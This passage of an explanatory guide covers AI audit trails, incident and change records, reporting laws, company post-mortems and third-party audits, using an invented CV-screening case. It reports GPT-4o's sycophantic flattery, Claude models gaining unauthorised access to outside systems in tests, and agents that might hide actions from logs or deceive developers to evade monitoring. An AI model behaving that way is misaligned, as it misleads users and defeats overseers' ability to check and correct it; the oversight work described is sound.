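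Shaw ran everything on one laptop, assumed that operators were honest, and did not test power failures. The results are good evidence that a system can refuse to act without a record, but they do not show that it would resist a dishonest administrator.

### Write-once storage, a timestamp or a blockchain

Write-once storage does not allow a record to be changed or deleted before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient for internal audits when combined with a hash chain. The employer could use it to check that recruiters had not altered old decisions, provided the people who run the storage do not report to the head of recruitment. The set date has to match the retention schedule, or the employer cannot delete CVs on time.

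A log is less convincing when the owner of its storage is a party to the dispute. Brömme notes that if a company runs the log itself, outsiders still have to trust the company. It could, for example, fill a second store with a more favorable history and hand that over instead.

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anchoring means publishing a hash, usually the root of a Merkle tree, on the blockchain while the company keeps the records. This provides the same basic evidence as a timestamp, that the hash existed by a certain time.

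Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain also lets parties that never agreed on a timestamp authority check the hash, even if the company that published it no longer exists. Everyone can also see conflicting entries from the same account, which makes it harder to keep two versions. However, the parties still need to know which account belongs to the company, and somebody has to preserve the records. The researchers did not test blockchains and timestamps side by side, so their comparison rests on argument.

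Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Larger groups reduce the number of payments but leave more of the recent events unprotected. According to *snaproot* (2026), the service OpenTimestamps can cover any number of documents with one Bitcoin transaction. Another service, OriginStamp, collects hashes on a central system before publishing them, so its users depend on a single operator.

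A blockchain would add little for the invented vendor and employer, because they can use their existing contract to name a timestamp authority and agree to exchange hashes every night. Blockchain anchoring makes more sense when agents from companies with no such agreement deal with each other.

### Events that never reached the log

These methods protect only records that exist. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals, and Zhao and colleagues prove that signing cannot guarantee it. For example, an agent might send two approved emails and log both. If it also sent an unapproved email without logging it, the log, its signatures and any outside copies of its hashes would be the same, so examining them could not reveal whether the unapproved email was sent.

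Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. The number of cases is small, but the difference is what one would expect from the proof.

A second record can show that an entry is missing from a log without showing why. In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, a signed agent log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. This does not prove that the agent sent the fourth, because people use the same account. The employer in the CV case should therefore give its interview agent its own email account.

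*Notarized Agents* (2026) moves the recording to the service that receives an agent's request. The service signs a receipt that the agent's operator cannot forge, but this works only with services that take part. *Agent Authenticator* sends a regular signed signal. An interruption in the signal shows that the recorder was off, but not what the agent did in the meantime.

Numbering the actions is simpler. If a log contains numbers 1, 2 and 4, entry 3 is missing. But there is no gap in the numbers if the last entry is missing or an action bypassed the counter.

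Where no reliable counter exists, two incomplete logs can give an estimate of what both missed. Biologists count wild animals in a similar way, by checking how many animals from a first catch turn up in a second:

estimated total = (entries in log A × entries in log B) ÷ entries in both

Suppose one log contains 180 of an agent's emails, another contains 150, and 135 appear in both. The estimated total is 180 × 150 ÷ 135 = 200. Together the logs contain 195 different emails, so about five are probably missing from both. The formula assumes that an email missing from one log is no more likely than others to be missing from the second.

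Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method by replaying agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. The method estimated the number of actions from ordinary logs and the final state of the data that the agents had changed. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 90%, which is too low to show that the method met the study's standard. Without the final state of the data, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

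The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a further fifth of the actions that left no trace in the final data. The interval was barely wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time. An agent that deliberately hides certain actions could cause this kind of loss, so a low estimate is weak evidence that few actions are missing. A high estimate is still a good reason to search for them.

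## Records of incidents, corrections and changes

When a measure crosses its threshold, people have to decide whether something is wrong, what to do about it and whether the fix worked. An auditor can judge those decisions a year later only if someone recorded who knew what at the time.

### One alarm from detection to closure

In the invented case, the vendor releases version 4.3 of the CV tool, which runs on a newer language model from the same supplier, on Monday 2 November 2026. Before the release, the vendor scores the 300 reference CVs and finds that their average score has fallen by 1.1 points since January, within the plan's limit of 3.

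Two weeks later, the employer's compliance officer does the monthly review of complaints and recruiters' notes. Three recruiters think the tool has become too hard on people returning from a career break. The plan requires an inquiry when three reports raise the same concern.

| Step | Who writes it | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, 16 November, 10:20 | S. Moreau, employer's compliance officer | The three notes, dated 5, 11 and 13 November, with application numbers; the row of the plan that applies |
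| Triage, 14:00 | T. Okafor, vendor's product lead | Real alarm: the 24 reference CVs with a career break of over a year score 14 points lower under 4.3; the other 276 show no average change |
| Severity, 15:30 | S. Moreau | High: people may lose jobs, probably women more often than men, and the tool is still scoring |
| Preserving evidence, 17:00 | L. Brandt, vendor's security lead | Copy of 4.3 with its settings and instructions; stop on deleting log entries since 2 November; request to the supplier to keep its own entries; hashes lodged with the employer's internal audit |
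| Decision, 18:00 | R. Haddad, head of recruitment, and T. Okafor | Return to 4.2 overnight; rejected options: a warning to recruiters, or no tool at all; known drawback: 4.2 exceeded the 5% limit in October |
| Correction, 17–20 November | T. Okafor and R. Haddad | 4.2 in service from 07:10; vendor rescores 790 applications with a long break, and 181 join the recommended list; recruiters reread those 181 and reopen 118 |
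| Check, 23 November | A. Silva, internal audit | The 24 reference CVs score within one point of January; all 118 applicants have heard from the employer, but seven had applied for jobs that others now hold |
| Plan update and closure, 30 November | S. Moreau | Plan, version 4: reference scores by group of applicants; weekly reading of notes for a month after each release |

The reference test missed the problem because it averaged the scores of all 300 CVs. A 14-point drop in 24 of them lowers that average by only 1.1 points (24 × 14 ÷ 300).

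Triage is the first sorting of real alarms from false ones. Staff must record the reason for each decision, even when they judge the alarm false. Otherwise an auditor who finds 40 alarms and three incidents can't tell whether staff investigated the other 37 or ignored them. Moreau sets the severity because the vendor has an interest in a low rating.

Brandt copies version 4.3 before anyone replaces it. If the vendor had restored 4.2 without keeping a copy of 4.3, the scores would have recovered, but investigators might never have learned why the scores fell.

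Going back to 4.2 fixes only future scores, so someone also has to find the applicants recruiters have already rejected. Scores vary between runs, so some of the 181 would have joined the list by chance. To estimate how many, the vendor also rescores 790 applications without a career break, and 19 of them join the list. The update therefore probably accounts for about 160 of the 181.

### When an incident has to go to an authority

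The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the list of harms that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

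The two American laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, if this leads to death or injury
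- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's expert help with a biological weapon
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
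| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system; the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Clock starts when | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
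| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

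The European deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Article 73 counts the 15 days from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that then took three weeks to find the link would already be late. It is therefore risky to rely on *Serious incident reporting*, a guide from the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence, which says the clock starts only once the provider has also established a likely link.

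In the CV case, if Article 73 already applied to hiring tools and the lower scores amounted to unlawful discrimination, the reporting deadline would depend on when the employer and vendor became aware of the problem. If they became aware on 16 November, when Moreau read the notes, the report would be due by 1 December. An authority might argue for 5 November, when a recruiter wrote the first note, and the report would then be due by 20 November. The later awareness date seems more reasonable, since one odd score hardly amounts to knowledge of discrimination, but the record needs to include both dates so that somebody else can decide.

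The deadline could be much shorter if other customers used the same version. According to Springlex, a widespread infringement includes the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. A vendor with customers in Spain, Poland and Germany might therefore have two days to report. It could meet that deadline by submitting an incomplete report first and a full one later.

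The employer must also report serious incidents that it identifies. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires a deployer to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the duties in Article 73. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. The employer should therefore log when it contacted the provider as well as when the provider replied.

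Article 73 also bars a provider that is investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has told the authorities. It isn't obvious whether this covers returning to an older version, since the purpose of doing so is to stop the harm. The question matters much less if the provider keeps an untouched copy of the faulty version, as Brandt did.

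In the United States, the biggest difference is how much a developer must know before the reporting period begins. Under SB 53, a developer that is slow to confirm its suspicions could argue that it has not yet discovered an incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) leaves less room for this argument, because the period begins once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A developer subject to both laws should record when it learned each important fact and plan to report within 72 hours.

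California and New York require their reporting systems to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. According to the legal text at Counsel Stack, California will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. New York will do so from 2028. Outsiders will therefore be able to see how many incidents were reported, but not check how a developer handled any of them.

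### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Many failures never reach these legal thresholds, and outsiders learn about them mostly from post-mortems, the accounts that companies publish after an incident. One of the most detailed is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers.

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

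The checks before release had mostly looked good. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the positive results.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own combined to weaken the main reward signal in training, which had kept flattery in check. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. The user trial was a poor test for flattery because it also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it.

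OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals for two days after the release. It recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI does not mention any privacy limits on its diagnosis. It also gives no figures for the trial or for how much more sycophantic the model became, so outsiders can follow the sequence of decisions but cannot check the evidence for them. Its main remedy is to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

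### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic took much longer to find a set of faults in its Claude models in August 2025. Users began to complain early in the month, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

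The first bug began on 5 August and misdirected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, sending them to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began.

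The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that had caused it. The third bug came from a change to how Claude picks each next word, and sometimes made the model drop the most probable word. The post-mortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of that change. Anthropic reversed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

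Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. But some evidence was available without reading anything private. A count of short requests on the long-text servers would in principle have exposed the first bug, and software can search for unexpected characters without showing the text to anyone. Anthropic has since added a test of that kind and promised to run quality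 evaluations continuously on its live systems.

Incident records also need to define "closed", because a company can mark an incident as resolved before the fix is fully in place. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September and links to the post-mortem. According to the post-mortem, Anthropic was still rolling out the routing fix on Amazon's platform. The bug had affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there. Still, a customer on that platform who read only the status page would have thought the work was finished.

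### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar sequence followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, rather than in the servers that run the models.

| Change | Introduced | Corrected | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
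| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's pause | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. An unrelated display change then hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

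Anthropic had tested the instruction to be brief for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the prompt, and to have more staff use exactly the version that customers get.

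LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident instead of an explanation weeks later. This criticism is fair for the deletion bug, which left users wondering what they were doing wrong, but less fair for the first change, since Anthropic says it explained the new default in an in-product message. Most users kept the lower setting despite that message.

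All of these accounts come from the companies that made the mistakes, and companies can choose which mistakes to publish. Still, in each account numerical tests missed the problem while some people noticed that something was wrong. The three recruiters' notes in the CV case are the same kind of warning, and a company that dismisses such remarks as anecdotes loses one of its better ways to detect problems.

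### What a change record contains

Moreau could trace the lower scores to version 4.3 because the vendor had recorded the release. That invented entry reads as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Version 4.2 to 4.3: newer language model, identified by its dated version; instructions to the model unchanged |
| Reason | Supplier will withdraw the old model on 31 March 2027 |
| Approval | T. Okafor, 30 October 2026, after a review of the monitoring plan with the employer on 29 October |
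| Tests | 300 reference CVs: average down 1.1 points; no results by group |
| Substantial modification? | No; reasons attached |
| Way back | 4.2 remains installed; rehearsal on 28 October took 40 minutes |
| Outcome | Reversed on 17 November; link to the incident record |

The vendor can go back to 4.2 only until the supplier withdraws the old model. After March, the vendor would have to repair 4.3 or switch the tool off.

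Temporary fixes should also be recorded. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround after finding that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next word. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, but it had been hiding a deeper fault, which became the third bug. A change record can specify the test that must pass before anyone removes a workaround, although it can't prevent a wrong diagnosis.

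Changing one thing at a time also makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. OpenAI combined several changes in its April update, and afterwards could say only that each may have contributed. The CV vendor would have had the same difficulty if it had rewritten its instructions in the same release as the new model.

### Changes that the supplier does not announce

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates. A vendor that builds on another company's model cannot rely on such promises, and recording the model's dated version only partly protects it. Anthropic's 2025 bugs arose in the servers and software that run the models, so a customer's log could have shown the same model name before, during and after the bugs.

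The vendor's weekly test might not have caught them either. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, about two of the 300 reference CVs are affected. Even if both lose 40 points, the average falls by less than 0.3 points. The vendor would do better to also count the individual scores that change more than usual between runs, and to repeat the test on several days.

When such a test raises an alarm and the vendor has changed nothing, the vendor should still open a change record, listing the source as "supplier, unconfirmed". It can then ask the supplier about specific dates and add the answer to the record. If the supplier denies any change, the record should include the denial.

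### When a change becomes a substantial modification

A substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment even if only its current customer will use it. Recital 128 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, mentions a new operating system as a possible trigger. A change can therefore matter legally even if the model stays the same, though most updates are harder to classify than a new operating system.

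*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The retailer may then become the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties.

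Four smaller changes are less clear:

- using the tool for every job the company advertises
- retraining it on the latest 12 months of applications
- changing the weights and the shortlist cutoff through the vendor's own settings
- replacing the underlying language model, with a significant effect on accuracy

The invented vendor is in the last of these situations. According to Schnurr, the answer depends largely on which changes the original assessment anticipated. Providers can therefore choose a broad assessment at the start to avoid new ones later, so an auditor should check whether the vendor tested the range of changes it claimed to cover. A statement such as "We may replace the language model" is a weak basis for an exemption, and a list of permitted effects on scores, including limits for each group of applicants, would be better.

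Under Article 43, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, providers of hiring tools carry out their own assessment, without an outside body. The vendor therefore decides whether its own change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment. Its written reasons may be the only evidence that it considered the question, and they are stronger evidence if it dated them before the release. In the invented case, the vendor assumed in the reasons attached to version 4.3 that scores would hardly change for any group. It has to reconsider those reasons before it releases a repaired version.

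The employer needs its own change records. If it lowers the shortlist cutoff from 60 to 50, the vendor's log may show no new version, even though the change affects who is shortlisted.

Reviewing one system at a time can also miss a change in risk. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its software within a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the second system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on, and its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. The first provider's change record should therefore list who receives the software's estimates and when the provider warned them, and the hospital should record whether it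 tested the two systems together after the update.

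## How auditors test the records

Logs, incident files and change records are weak evidence until someone outside the team tests them. The term "audit" covers many kinds of test, which support very different conclusions.

### What each examination can conclude

The invented CV tool could go through any of the examinations in this table.

| Examination | Examiner and access | A conclusion it can support | What it leaves open |
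|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Employees outside the monitored team; nearly everything the company holds | Staff carried out the October check as planned | Whether outsiders should believe this |
| Certification of a management system | Outside certifier; policies, interviews and some records | The vendor has working procedures for managing AI risks | Whether the tool treats applicants fairly |
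| Independent assurance of a specific claim | Outside examiner; the records that bear on the claim | The 7% that the employer reported for October is correct | Everything outside the claim |
| Outside testing of behaviour | Researchers or journalists; inputs and outputs only | The tool lowers a CV's score when a career break is added | What happened to real applicants |

Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the value of an internal audit for accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit in charge, and that a product team checking its own work is not really auditing.

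Certifiers usually work from ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. They ask whether a vendor tests its releases and corrects faults. This vendor did both, so it could have held a valid certificate in November 2026 while version 4.3 was marking down people who had taken a career break.

Accountants offer two levels of assurance on a specific claim, and readers easily confuse them. With reasonable assurance, the examiner does enough work to state that the claim is correct. With limited assurance, she does less work and states only that she found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

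Outside testers have the least access, but they can test a system without permission if it is open to the public. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in a company's controlled tests, and that no single examiner sees the whole system.

### An audit of the CV tool's monitoring

In this invented example, the employer hires an outside auditor in February 2027 to check a claim it makes to applicants: "We monitor our screening tool according to a written plan, and a recruiter looks at every CV before we reject anyone." She checks whether the claim was true in October 2026.

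She and the employer first agree on **criteria**. They take "according to a written plan" to mean version 3 of the plan, including its deadlines. They disagree about "looks at". The employer wants to count any case in which the recruiter opened the tool's one-sentence reason, but the auditor refuses because an applicant would understand the phrase to mean looking at the CV itself. They settle on a definition they can check against the log: the recruiter opened the CV file before recording the rejection. They also agree that the claim fails if more than 5% of rejections break this rule.

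Next the auditor checks that **the log is complete**. The employer has already matched the tool's log with its applicant database, but it controls the database too, so she asks the employer's email provider how many confirmations of receipt went out in October. The provider reports 20,031, while the database contains 20,000 applications. The employer says 31 people withdrew, and she finds all 31 withdrawal requests. She then picks 40 confirmations and looks for each application in the log. She samples from the confirmations because a sample drawn from the log couldn't reveal missing applications.

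Anthropic made a mistake of this kind in 2026. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests of its Claude models and disclosed three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search, which an AI agent had helped to run, may have been careful, but it missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

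The auditor first checks the log's hashes against the copies that outsiders hold, then draws the sample herself. She takes 100 of the 13,034 applicants whom the tool did not recommend and recruiters rejected, and 50 of the 620 whom the tool recommended but recruiters rejected. The employer learns the application numbers only after she has drawn the sample, so nobody can alter the selected files in advance.

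The auditor traces each case from the CV's digital fingerprint to the tool's version, the score, the recruiter's decision and the email to the applicant. Every case has a named recruiter and a time. The recruiter opened the CV in every case in the group of 50, but did not open it in 39 cases in the group of 100.

She also **recomputes a reported measure**, the share of applications not recommended that met every requirement, which the employer had reported as 7%. The stored verdicts contain 14 that did, 183 that did not and three blanks, which the employer had counted as "did not". Leaving out the blanks gives 7.1%, and counting all three as meeting the requirements gives 8.5%. Both figures are above the plan's 5% limit, so the mistake did not change the decision, but she still reports it.

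METR (2026) found nearly the same error in a real case when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and a single answer can matter in a survey that small.

Finally, she **follows one alarm to closure**. The reviewers finished on 3 November, and R. Haddad, the head of recruitment, told the vendor the next day, within the plan's limit of two working days. The second reading of the affected job profiles was due on 18 November, but recruiters finished it on the 24th because the fault in version 4.3 had taken up their time. The file contains a new decision for every applicant whose case they reopened, but no explanation of why the tool had passed these people over. The auditor accepts that the employer corrected the decisions but not that it solved the problem, so she asks the employer to reopen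 the alarm.

### How to word the failed test

An auditor's finding normally states the rule, the facts, the cause, the effect and the remedy, so that the client cannot accept the finding without acting on it.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A recruiter opens the CV before rejecting an applicant |
| Condition | In 39 of 100 sampled rejections of applicants whom the tool did not recommend, the log contains no opening of the CV. The 95% interval is 30% to 49%, or about 3,900 to 6,400 people in October |
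| Cause | Recruiters can reject applicants from the list of scores. Four of the six interviewed do so on busy days |
| Effect | If the tool misread one of these CVs, no recruiter could have noticed. The statement to applicants is untrue |
| Recommendation | Correct the statement now. Change the screen so that recruiters see the CV before they decide. Repeat the test in three months |
| Response | Accepted by R. Haddad; new statement by 1 March 2027 |

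"Some recruiters could be more thorough" would describe the same facts and hide the scale of the problem.

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each half of the claim. She writes that the employer followed its monitoring plan in October "except for" the late second reading and the alarm that was closed too early. Accountants call this a qualified conclusion. She writes that the claim about the CVs is incorrect.

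If recruiters must open every CV, as she proposes, some will open it and close it again without reading it, and the log will still show full compliance. The repeat test should therefore also include made-up applications with wrong recommendations.

### A trial of third-party assurance

This procedure checks a single claim. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a much broader examination in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), covering how an organisation built a system as well as what the system does. They use "assurance" for a constructive review that outsiders repeat throughout a system's life, and "audit" for a later, more punitive check of outcomes. Diakopoulos, by contrast, suggests "assurance" as a name for a product team's review of its own work. A customer whose supplier offers "assurance" should therefore ask who carried out the review and what it covered.

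In one design, the examiner identifies the people in six roles, from leaders and developers to end users and affected communities. She interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the original business case to monitoring, and collects data, code and documents. A grid describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. The system as a whole receives one of four grades, the lowest of which means the examiner had too little access to judge.

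Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down, and seven about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They also gave six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked what they thought.

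The interviews revealed serious problems. Pressure to do something with AI had driven the document project, with little evidence that it was technically feasible. An end user of the housing system wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. In one project, the developers had barely consulted the intended users and were, in one participant's words, "building something that no one was asking for". Staff turnover in both projects had also left gaps in what anyone could remember, which is a good reason to examine a system early.

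Most of the experts found the framework complete and easy to learn. Three warned that examiners with different skills or judgement could make mistakes, and one said these could be "quite severe". Another could not imagine any former employer submitting to third-party assurance.

The study by Kim and colleagues is weak evidence that the method works. They tested their own framework, had no comparison group, and found the experts through professional contacts and referrals. More importantly, they collected no data, performance results or documents from the two systems, so they tested only the half of the method that relies on interviews. An examiner who had only interviews should probably award the lowest overall grade. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these limits, call their evidence exploratory, and disclose that their funding came partly from a university centre sponsored by PwC, a large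 accounting firm.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports Anthropic publishes on its models. In October 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. As of July 2026, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty.

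The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. That reason would no longer hold for a more capable model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

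The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An examiner working only from the published report would therefore have reached a more favourable view, and could not have known that the withheld examples pointed the other way. Readers learn that the examples counted against Anthropic but cannot judge how much.

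METR's evaluators saw extensive internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

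METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The CV tool's auditor cannot publish applicants' CVs, but she could similarly list which conclusions rest on unpublished material.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The auditor in the invented case could settle what "looks at every CV" means in an afternoon, but nobody has an equally testable definition of "low" catastrophic risk. METR's reviews are therefore closer to expert opinion than to assurance of a claim.

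### New York City's compulsory audits

When the law requires an audit, a company cannot decline it. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so the employer in the invented case would publish its ratio of 0.75 for women and could keep using the tool under this law. A yearly calculation would also probably miss a fault like the one in version 4.3, which lasted 15 days.

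Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has judged its tool exempt, or uses no tool at all.

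Nearly all the published audits reported ratios that met the four-fifths rule. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

The hypothetical employer could make the same argument, since recruiters make every final decision, but it would be hard to defend given the audit finding. If recruiters reject about 39% of the applicants in one group without opening their CVs, those rejections rest almost entirely on the tool's score.

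Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which handles complaints under the law and had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's information line, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

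The Comptroller's figures are more informative about enforcement than the student study, because two examiners reviewed the same companies and got very different results. The number of recorded violations evidently depended on how thoroughly the examiner looked. The shortage of complaints does not show compliance either, since applicants rarely know that software has scored them.

### Who pays, who is competent and who gets in

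The CV tool's auditor works for the employer she has just found to be misleading applicants, and that employer can choose someone else next year. Local Law 144 excludes auditors who helped build or use the tool or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it does not stop the audited company from choosing and paying the auditor. Illinois will face the same question about auditor independence when its annual audits of large AI developers begin in 2028.

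Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar condition, that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it. The company has begun to give METR access like that of its own employees, and METR will publish its results. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

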